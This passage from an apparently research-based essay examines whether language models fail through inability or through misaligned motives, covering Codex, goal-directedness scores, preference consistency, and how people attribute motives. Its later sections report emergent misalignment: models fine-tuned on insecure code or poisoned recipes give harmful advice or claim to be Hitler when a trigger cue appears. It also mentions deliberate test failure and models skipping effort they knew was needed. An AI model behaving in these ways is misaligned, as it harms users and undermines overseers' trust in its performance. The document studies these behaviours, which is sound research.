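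Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it could have done better after the buggy ones. They didn't test directly whether it could tell what the user wanted. They assumed that it would be easy to train Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code, and on that basis called it misaligned.

The comparison doesn't show which failures Codex could have avoided. Suppose a model solves 30 problems out of 100 after correct examples and 20 after buggy ones. At least ten of its 80 failures after the buggy examples are on problems it can solve. The other 70 may be too hard for it, or it may be able to solve some of them with a better prompt.

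The gap may also be wider in larger models partly because their scores have further to fall. In a separate test with ordinary prompts, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of problems at the first attempt, and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. A model whose best score is 13.2% can't fall by more than 13.2 percentage points, even if it copies every bug in its prompt. So a narrow gap in a weak model may only mean that it could solve few problems in the first place.

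### Did the bugs confuse the model?

Another possible explanation is that the buggy examples were so unlike Codex's training data that it stopped working properly and was not capable of writing good code after such a prompt. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on what the training data contained and not on any test of the model.

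More direct evidence comes from other models, on tasks of choosing the right label for each item. A language model calculates in a series of layers, each revising the result of the one before. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), researchers worked out what answer a model would have given if it had stopped at each layer. After correctly labelled examples, its answers tended to get more accurate from layer to layer. After wrongly labelled examples, they improved similarly at first but got worse in the later layers, so the models would have been more accurate if they had stopped early.

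The models seem to have got part of the way to the right answer and then moved away from it. If the false examples had only confused them, we would expect poor answers at every layer. Cutting off the later layers alters the network, so by Chen and colleagues' standard these models were capable of better answers than they gave.

Whether a user would have preferred those answers is less certain. Someone who labels every cheerful review "negative" and every gloomy one "positive" may be using the words in their own way, and a helpful assistant might follow that usage. But the results were similar when the researchers chose the labels at random, so there was no consistent usage to follow.

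A large drop in performance can be mostly due to inability. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports how well models finished partly written programs. On one set of problems, they solved between 41.1% and 54.9% when given a sound beginning, and between 0.5% and 3.1% when the beginning contained a potential bug. With no beginning at all, the same models solved only 3.9% to 9.3%, so most of the drop came from losing the help of a sound beginning. Only the difference of a few points between starting with a potential bug and starting with nothing suggests that the models had ability they didn't use.

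Even those few points are hard to interpret. In some cases, the models carried on as if the bug weren't there. In others, the bug changed what they wrote a good deal, but the program still didn't work. The researchers suggest that in the second kind of case the model may have recognised the bug but been unable to get round it, which sounds more like trying and failing.

### What the Codex conditions leave open

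The conditions for misalignment can show that some models are misaligned, but they can't show that any model is aligned. Suppose a tiny model writes broken code whatever anyone does to it. It can't write working code, so it doesn't meet the conditions, whether it is trying to help, trying to cheat or not trying to do anything. A text predictor that only ever receives excellent code to continue may not meet them either, because its output happens to be what users want.

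The conditions may also classify too many models as misaligned. Suppose the assistant that reported 31 jars gets the right answer, 34, when the shopkeeper asks it to count one row at a time. It was then already capable of counting correctly, and it could tell that the shopkeeper wanted a correct count. By these conditions it is misaligned, but Christiano would call the miscount a mistake. People often make slips like this, for example when they type "their" for "there". Chen and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition has problems, but they don't list them.

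One way to rule out random slips is to look for a pattern in the errors. Codex wrote more bugs after buggy examples than after correct ones, as one would expect of a system that continues whatever it is given. Random slips should have been about as common after either.

Another difficulty is that users want several things at once. A programmer may want code that works, is short, and is readable to colleagues. A model that fails on one of these may be doing as well as it can overall, so researchers need to know how the user would weigh them. The Codex example is easy in this respect, because no user wants a count that stops one too early.

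Chen and colleagues thought that a fully aligned code model would always write the best code it could, and they suggested training on human feedback as one way to get closer to this. Such training may fall short because, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it stops penalising errors properly once they become too subtle for people to notice. A model could therefore keep making subtle mistakes it could have avoided, and the people judging it would not know.

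### Measuring performance against ability

The Codex conditions can identify cases of misalignment, but they don't measure how much of its ability a model uses. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

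They object that earlier measures, including those of Orseau and MacDermott and their colleagues, mix up motive and capability. For example, a mouse with a blocked nose might go towards the cheese only 60% of the time. Its MEG score would be about 0.02, compared with 0.19 for the mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time, although it may want the cheese just as much. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve:

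goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Here "actual" is the agent's average result on the task, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the best average result the agent could get with its relevant abilities. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the agent does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers have misjudged its abilities. If 60% is the best the mouse with the blocked nose can do, its score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 1.

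Nobody can observe "full use" directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by dividing a task into parts and testing the model on each part separately. Their tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model acts by typing commands. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height.

In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five. To find out how well it could do this, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the largest estimated heights. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.6 cm tall, and the simulated errors are +0.2, −0.5 and +0.3. The builder's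 estimates are 9.2, 7.5 and 7.9, so it picks the blocks of 9.0 and 7.6 cm and gets a tower of 16.6 cm instead of 17.0. The average height over 10,000 such simulations is an estimate of what the model would achieve if it made full use of its ability to measure blocks.

In another task, the model is told the heights of the blocks and has to divide all of them into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers, while the program replaces one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupts with a passage from Wikipedia. The hardest version combines measuring the blocks, finding a good arrangement and building it. The separate tests for these tasks cover how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it works out their heights, how well it picks the best one, and how reliably it builds an arrangement that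 someone else has chosen.

### Skipped measurements

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All eight are far behind the leading models of late 2026. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the simulated world's replies, which made them hard to score.

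Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities, even though the tasks involved at most five blocks. They often took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Its towers were worse than they could have been.

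Models' goal-directedness scores sometimes differed from their success at the task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when someone else had chosen them, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't do the combined task perfectly either, but they scored very highly because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

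The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also had them build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell partway through, and recorded whether they rebuilt it or gave up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild. This is some evidence that the measure reflects a lasting feature of a model, though all the tasks involved blocks.

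### Why a weak model can score higher

An invented example shows how the measure separates effort from success. The random baseline is 15 cm, the average combined height of two blocks picked at random. With five blocks to choose from, a perfect builder would average 17.5 cm. A strong model could average 17.4 cm but only reaches 16.2 cm, because it measures each block once and starts building. A weak model could average only 15.8 cm because it reads the measurements badly, but it reaches that height.

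strong model: (16.2 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5

weak model: (15.8 − 15) / (15.8 − 15) = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1

The strong model builds taller towers, so it would be the better one to use. But it achieves only half of the improvement over chance that it is capable of, while the weak model achieves all of the improvement it can. This fits Christiano's view that an assistant with little ability can be just as aligned as a very capable one.

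The score becomes unreliable as ability gets close to zero. A very weak model that could average 15.1 cm but actually averages 15.05 cm would score 0.5. If the researchers measured its actual average 0.1 cm too high, its score would be 1.5, and if they measured it 0.1 cm too low, the score would be −0.5. The same errors would move the strong model's score only to 0.54 or 0.46.

If a model has no relevant ability at all, full use is no better than chance, and neither is anything else it does:

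(15 − 15) / (15 − 15) = 0 / 0

This has no value. The model doesn't get a low score for goal-directedness, because there is no ability for it to use or waste.

The same thing happens in the cases that Christiano doubted. Suppose half of a shopper's customers want apples and half want oranges. The right fruit is worth 1 and the wrong fruit 0. A shopper that can't detect anything about who wants which will average 0.5, whether it always buys apples, always buys oranges or tosses a coin. Its score for giving customers what they want is therefore 0/0. So if the task is to do what H wants, and that can vary, the measure is undefined for a system that can't recognise or communicate with H. The same shopper might be excellent at picking ripe fruit, and its score for that would be defined.

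Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour. MEG gives a score of 0 to any system that can't affect its supposed goal. As Rajcic and Søgaard point out in a similar case, 0 is also the highest score available, so it doesn't show that the system lacks the goal. They suggest that taking ability into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, might handle this case. It does, but only by giving the stone no score. That seems right, since nothing the stone could do would be evidence of a craving.

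When a model failed to understand a task, Everitt and colleagues left it out of the results for that task. They also excluded runs that went on for too long, which happened mostly with smaller models. These exclusions were sensible, but they mean that the results come from models with at least a modest grasp of the task.

### Do the separate tests show what a model can do?

The estimate of full use relies on tests in which the model may also not make a full effort. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to estimate the height of a block that was 9.46 cm tall. It took three readings, the last "for good measure", and answered 9.26 cm. A single reading of that block has a typical error of 0.95 cm. Averaging three readings reduces this to 0.55 cm, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to about 0.09 cm. The model was free to take a hundred readings, so its answer reflects both its ability to measure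 and the number of readings it took.

Everitt and colleagues plausibly assume that a short test requires less goal-directedness than a long task. But they also use the number of readings a model takes in this same test as another sign of goal-directedness, so they can't treat it as a test of ability alone. If a model doesn't try its hardest on the tests, its score on the main task will be too high. For instance, if the strong model's test results suggest that it could average only 16.8 cm, its score rises from 0.5 to 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. The finding that most models fell short still holds, since any that held back on the tests would have fallen even further short of their real ability.

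Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system might also fail a test on purpose to serve some other aim.

A more serious worry is that combining the parts of a task is an ability in itself. Someone who can cook each dish of a dinner separately may still burn one when cooking them all at once, even if they try hard. If a model can't combine its skills, the method will overestimate what the model could have done and give it too low a score.

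Everitt and colleagues reply that, in the records they read of what the models did, the models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring the blocks before stacking them, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The Gemini models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task alone, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain their failures.

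But leading a model through a task also means it doesn't have to keep track of what to do next, just as the cook would do better with someone calling out when to turn down each pan. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should probably measure again is better evidence of a failure to try. The model evidently knew what to do next, and it had already shown that it could measure. It is hard to name an ability it lacked, unless acting on one's own advice counts as an ability.

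### Trying to do something else

A model that skips measurements may be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how directed a model is towards the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the model to keep its output short or finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. They compare this to how people and animals balance their goals against saving energy.

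Whether this would make the model less aligned depends on what H wants. An assistant that saves H time by settling for a tower half a centimetre shorter may be doing what H would like, as the fruit program does when it buys apples without asking. In the experiment, though, the instructions were to build the tallest possible tower, with no limit on measurements, so it is hard to defend any one interpretation of what H wanted.

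Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more basic, because any goal can be described in more or less detail. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. Similarly, an AI system that makes a poor attempt at building the tallest possible tower may be making an excellent attempt at building a fairly tall one with little effort. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

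This is a good reason not to read too much into a score of 0.5. The concern matters less when researchers compare the same model in different conditions. Every model took more readings when its only task was to estimate a height, and that difference needs an explanation however one describes the goal.

A score of 1 isn't proof of good will, any more than a high MEG score is.

### Telling a model to try harder

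If a person could do better but isn't trying, encouragement may help. Everitt and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the two-block tower. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, it still did far worse than its abilities should have allowed. They tested one model on one task, so other models may respond differently.

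In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues ran a much broader study, testing five models on more than 1,300 small tasks. Before some of the tasks they added a sentence meant to motivate the model, such as a promise of $1,000, or to discourage it, such as a warning that the task was probably too hard and its effort would make no real difference. Another language model graded the results. Discouragement reliably led to shorter answers, less apparent effort and worse performance. Encouragement had mixed effects that varied by model.

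The effect of discouragement shows that a model's performance can fall while its abilities stay the same. Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits of language models may also come from too little effort. However, a user who says there is no point in trying hard also gives the model information about what they want. If the assistant then writes a short, careless answer, it could be responding to the user rather than showing that it doesn't care.

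The mixed effects of encouragement are also hard to interpret. If a model doesn't improve, it may have been doing its best already, or the encouragement may not have made it try harder. A promise of $1,000, for example, may not motivate a model that has no way to use the money.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models how motivated they were. The answers were fairly consistent, and models that reported more motivation for a task tended to do better at it, with a correlation of about 0.33 for ratings given beforehand. But the reports didn't separate wanting to do a task from being able to do it. The ratings fell into two groups, one about interest, challenge and value and the other about mastery and fear, but the two groups had a correlation of 0.66. When models explained a low rating, they sometimes called the task tedious and sometimes said they weren't capable of it.

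A model can also report strong motivation for something it can't do at all. The models rated their motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter highly, as people would expect of a person. This suggests that the reports are based at least partly on how people talk about motivation, which a model could have learned from text whatever its own motives were.

### Checking an action against the model's own map

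Arghal and colleagues agree that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. They tried to tell the two apart by looking inside a model as well as at its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to find its way through simple mazes. They showed it the whole maze at every step because language models that could see only part of a maze often wandered back and forth, which made it hard to tell whether they lacked ability or a goal.

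The model made more wrong moves in mazes that were larger or had more walls. This alone could mean either that it couldn't work out the route or that it wasn't consistently trying to. So the researchers used probes, as in the Othello experiment, to find where the model placed itself and the goal. The resulting maps were rough but preserved the approximate positions, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them.

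Researchers who can read a model's map of a maze can judge its moves against that map. If the goal is on the left but the map puts it on the right, a move to the right is a mistake about the maze, like that of the assistant who buys apples because he wrongly believes that H likes them. If the map puts the goal on the left and the model still moves right, a mistake about where the goal is can't explain the move. The model may have failed to plan a route, or it may have been heading for something else.

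In one version of the maze, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. It was almost certainly able to ignore the key, since it reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs and usually left the key where it was. It seems to have had a weak tendency to go for keys, which competed with the goal in its instructions.

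A probe can show that the network contains some information, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The model also needs enough ability to form a usable map of the maze. If it had no such map, researchers would have nothing to compare its moves with and could judge it only by its behaviour.

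## Do motives become easier to identify as models grow more capable?

Arghal and colleagues could compare a model's moves with its own map of a maze only because the model could form one. More capable models give researchers more evidence of this kind, so their motives may be easier to identify. They may also behave more consistently, which would make their motives easier to identify too. If weak systems have no motives, their errors should follow no consistent aim, and models should become more consistent once they are capable enough to aim at something. Researchers have tested models of many sizes for consistency, and the results only partly support this expectation.

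### Two ways to be wrong by three

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is the error-incoherence:

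error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose that two assistants repeatedly count the 34 jars on the shopkeeper's shelf. One always says 37. The other says 37 half the time and 31 the other half, at random. Both are always wrong by 3, so both have an average squared error of 9:

always 37: bias² = 9, variance = 0, error-incoherence = 0/9 = 0

37 or 31: bias² = 0, variance = 9, error-incoherence = 9/9 = 1

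A third assistant says 34 or 36 equally often. Its average squared error is 2, and bias and variance contribute 1 each, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. It counts much better than the assistant that always says 37, but its errors are less coherent. So error-incoherence can go up as a model improves.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about how the model would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models usually attempted each one at least 30 times.

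The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the less coherent their errors became. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less coherent. So the fact that hard questions take longer could explain at most part of the pattern.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, coherence stayed level or fell with size, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Both bias and variance fell with size on these questions, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

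In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained tiny networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Here too, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. The smaller networks eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance, so a weak system can be consistent just because it is stuck.

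A system can also be consistent because it is simple. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which some people ranked 60 animals, AI models, organisations and famous humans by intelligence, and others ranked them by how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. Only eleven people did the ranking, so this is mostly evidence of how people think about intelligence. They may think this way because a tick's behaviour is easier to sum up in one goal than a university's. A thermostat can get the highest possible MEG score for a two-way choice, so perfect consistency does not remove the doubt about whether a system wants anything.

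### What an error says about an aim

High error-incoherence is compatible with pursuing a consistent goal imprecisely. If an archer's arrows land evenly all round the bullseye, their average position is exactly on it. All her error is variance, which gives her an error-incoherence of 1, but she is obviously aiming at the bullseye. The assistant that says 37 or 31 may be like her. If it averaged nine independent counts, its variance would fall from 9 to 1, so its scattered answers contain good information about the number of jars. Hägele and colleagues found the same effect with o4-mini, whose variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged.

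Consistent errors are also a poor guide to motives. Hägele and colleagues treat errors dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But a model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia has an error-incoherence of 0 and probably just has a false belief. If it changes its answer after seeing an atlas, it was mistaken about Australia and had no goal of promoting Sydney. The CoinRun agent, the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, is different because it ran past coins that were in plain view.

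Measuring bias also requires knowing the target. Exam questions have right answers, but someone trying to discover a model's motive doesn't know in advance what the model is aiming at. If an archer is aiming at the next target over, her shots will look heavily biased to anyone who measures from the wrong one.

The safety questions have more to do with motives. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They picked this example because it was one of the most variable, but anyone who had asked only once might have concluded either that the model wanted to survive or that it didn't.

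Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems doing complex tasks are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. However, they chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what developers wanted. They worry that where the two differ, greater capability will remove other sources of error and leave models consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

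### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Another way to look for motives is to ask models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

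A model's preferences are circular if it prefers a parrot to a mug, a mug to a plant, and a plant to a parrot. Choosing at random would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time, and smaller models had them more often.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. Because a model may choose differently on different occasions, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

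P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the mean utility of $5,000 is 1 higher than that of a mug, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the money about 84% of the time.

If a model has consistent preferences, utilities worked out from some of its choices should predict the rest. Mazeika and colleagues report that they did so for GPT-4o with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for a program that chose at random. Across models, this accuracy had a correlation of about 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test. The expectation that consistency grows with capability fits this result much better than it fits the study of errors.

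But a model that scores badly on a general-knowledge test may also understand the outcomes badly, and so choose inconsistently even if its preferences are firm. In the same way, a child who can't read the menu will order inconsistently, however much she likes pizza. So the trend might show that larger models have firmer preferences, or only that they understand the question better.

Evidence from inside the networks doesn't settle this. Mazeika and colleagues used probes to look for the utilities in three Llama models of different sizes. The probes performed close to chance in small models and nearly as well as the fitted utilities in large ones. The poor results in small models don't show that those models lack preferences, because the researchers trained the probes on utilities calculated from the models' own choices. If a small model's choices are mostly noise because it misreads the questions,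 no probe could predict them well, whatever the model preferred.

Models that always answer "A", or always "B", whichever order the outcomes come in, pose a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that as an answer. They average the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, and find that the utilities then fit the models' other choices much better. This is reasonable for GPT-4o, which usually has a clear preference and falls back on one letter when it doesn't. But a tiny model that answers "A" to everything may not have understood the task, and the averaging makes it look indifferent too.

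A model's consistent preferences need not be its own. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician and recorded its choices. The utilities inferred from its choices as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Such close agreement between two politicians with similar views is unlikely to be an accident, so the model could evidently produce orderly preferences for whichever character the prompt named. On the role-play account, the Assistant's preferences may be another such set.

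### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Someone who really wants something will usually make some effort to get it. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models' preferences affect more than their choices between lettered options. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting only states a preference, and the model gives up nothing by doing so.

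Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models incentives to do good work. They first repeated the preference test on seven newer models, whose choices were very consistent. Fitted utilities predicted the choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and with 93.6% accuracy even for the fairly small Qwen3.5 9B. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, or translated from Chinese, as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. In each pair of entries, one outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome each would fund.

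The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when the researchers stressed the importance of performing well, the resulting entries beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. Entries did worse when winning would fund something harmful, beating entries written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may have been responding to that training rather than to any wider ranking of outcomes.

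Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices don't show that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. This seems right, but the result is weaker evidence about whether the models were trying to help. A good translator does the same work whether or not she approves of the holiday her client is saving up for. An assistant that worked harder for its favourite nationality would be worse in Christiano's sense. The results are a reason to doubt that these models want what they say they prefer, but they leave open whether the models want to give the user a good translation.

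A helper also needs consistent views about what somebody else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined models' estimates of how much a person would pay for things. If a model thinks you would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also think you would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. An assistant with inconsistent estimates may still be trying to get you what you want, but it is harder to tell, because an action that makes sense on one of its estimates may make no sense on another.

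### From insecure code to bad advice

If a weak model has no aims, training it on one kind of bad behaviour should teach it that behaviour and little else. But training a model on insecure code can change its behaviour much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in which the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when nobody had mentioned code.

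Turner and colleagues (2025) obtained the effect in models with about half a billion parameters. The smallest Llama model in which Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities has a billion. Either very small models can have motives that the preference tests fail to detect, or training can make a model behave badly across many subjects without giving it a motive.

Recent work on larger models supports the second explanation to some extent, because the bad behaviour can depend on cues unrelated to anyone's aims. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

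In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when the prompt told the model to put its answer in a format that Python programs use for text, 25.0% were misaligned. With that prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code.

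Another result complicates Marks and colleagues' explanation of why models stay well behaved when the users in the training examples ask for the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which users wanted the code for teaching. Despite this innocent reason, 7.1% of the model's answers were misaligned when the question was part of a similar classroom request. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect, so it may depend on the model.

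### Malice or a manner of speaking?

Emergent misalignment is arguably a change of motive. A model that had learned only a style of coding would not give bad medical advice. The new answers cover unrelated subjects and are often worse than anything in the training examples, and they are all bad for people. In the fish experiment, inability can't explain the bad answers, because the model answered the same sort of question well when the question had no connection with the sea. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged its knowledge.

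People's motives depend on their surroundings too. A man may be kind to his children and ruthless to his competitors, but competition gives him a reason to be ruthless. Being on a fishing trip or wanting the answer as a Python string gives no reason to harm someone. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn "conditional personas", different characters that appear in response to different cues. On this view, the harmful character might have a motive, and the cue determines only whether that character appears.

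One of their experiments suggests that the cues can work without the model understanding them. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When they later gave it the same instruction and asked its name in the answer format used in training, it said it was Hitler nearly every time. Similar instructions often had this effect, and so did an instruction never to adopt any unexpected characters, though the strength of the effect varied a lot between training runs. A model that understood the instruction never to adopt such characters, and was trying to follow it, would not say it was Hitler.

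A half-billion-parameter model that gives sinister answers might have learned that sinister answers tend to go together in the text it has read. This would be a broad change and a real propensity, and the model could still do harm. But wanting to harm someone requires much the same abilities as wanting to help them. The system has to be able to tell that someone is there and respond to what would be bad for that person in particular.

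Asking a model for recipes could test whether it is trying to harm people. Suppose that one user mentions a peanut allergy and another doesn't. A model that has only learned to sound like a poisoner might put arsenic in both recipes. If it instead gave peanuts to the allergic user and something else to the other, then switched to cashews on learning that the first user was actually allergic to those, an intent to harm them would explain its behavior much better. The test works only on a model that knows what an allergy is and can track who has one. If a tiny model put peanuts in both recipes, it might have no wish to harm anyone, or it might not know that peanuts could.

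## How readily do people see helpful motives that are not there?

Hardly anyone who uses an AI system runs a test like the one with peanuts and cashews, which takes some arranging. People mostly rely on their impression of the system, and a program that writes "Happy to help!" may well seem to want to help. That impression is weaker evidence the more often people have it about things that want nothing.

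### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle opens and closes like a door. The experimenters made the film by moving cardboard cutouts a little between exposures. They told the women only to write down what happened.

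All but one of the women described living things, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a girl. The remaining woman spoke almost entirely of rectangles and openings, but by the end even she was calling the large triangle "he".

A second group of 36 viewers were told to treat the shapes as people, so their answers can't show how readily viewers do this unprompted. They largely agreed with each other. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Five attributed a helpful motive to the small triangle, a cardboard shape, by describing it as protective, loyal or devoted.

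A third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle feels called upon to rescue the disc. In another, the disc has come to the large triangle's prison cell to kill the triangle. So it took very little for people to see a motive, but they could see opposite motives in the same movements.

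The viewers were partly right to see a purpose behind the movements, because Heider and Simmel had planned the film as a series of scenes, including a fight that the large triangle wins. But the purpose belonged to the people moving the cardboard. Similarly, when a text predictor continues a kind letter in a kind tone, the kindness may belong to the people who wrote the letters it learned from.

The calculation about the robot vacuum cleaner can be used to put a number on the value of such impressions. Suppose that viewers always see a living thing when there is one, and also see one in 33 cases out of 34 when there is only cardboard. The impression is then hardly more likely if the thing is alive:

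1 / (33/34) ≈ 1.03

Someone who put the odds at 1 to 20 beforehand, a probability of 4.8%, should raise that to 4.9%. This slightly understates the value of intuition as evidence, because the film was designed to look like a story. The same impression would be stronger evidence if it came from a machine that nobody had designed to produce it, but developers often give chat assistants names, friendly manners and the word "I".

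### The helper on the hill

Infants also seem to see helpfulness in moving shapes, so the tendency probably doesn't come from years of watching cartoons. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes that went part of the way up a hill and slipped back, as if it were failing to climb. A second shape sometimes pushed it up from below, and a third sometimes pushed it down. When offered the two pushers, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the one that had pushed it up. Infants had no such preference when the object on the hill had no eyes and never moved by itself, so they didn't simply like upward pushes.

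*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a much larger attempt to repeat the experiment. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and the analysis included 567 of them. Only 49.34% chose the helper, compared with 93% of the 28 infants in the original experiment. In the version with an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other.

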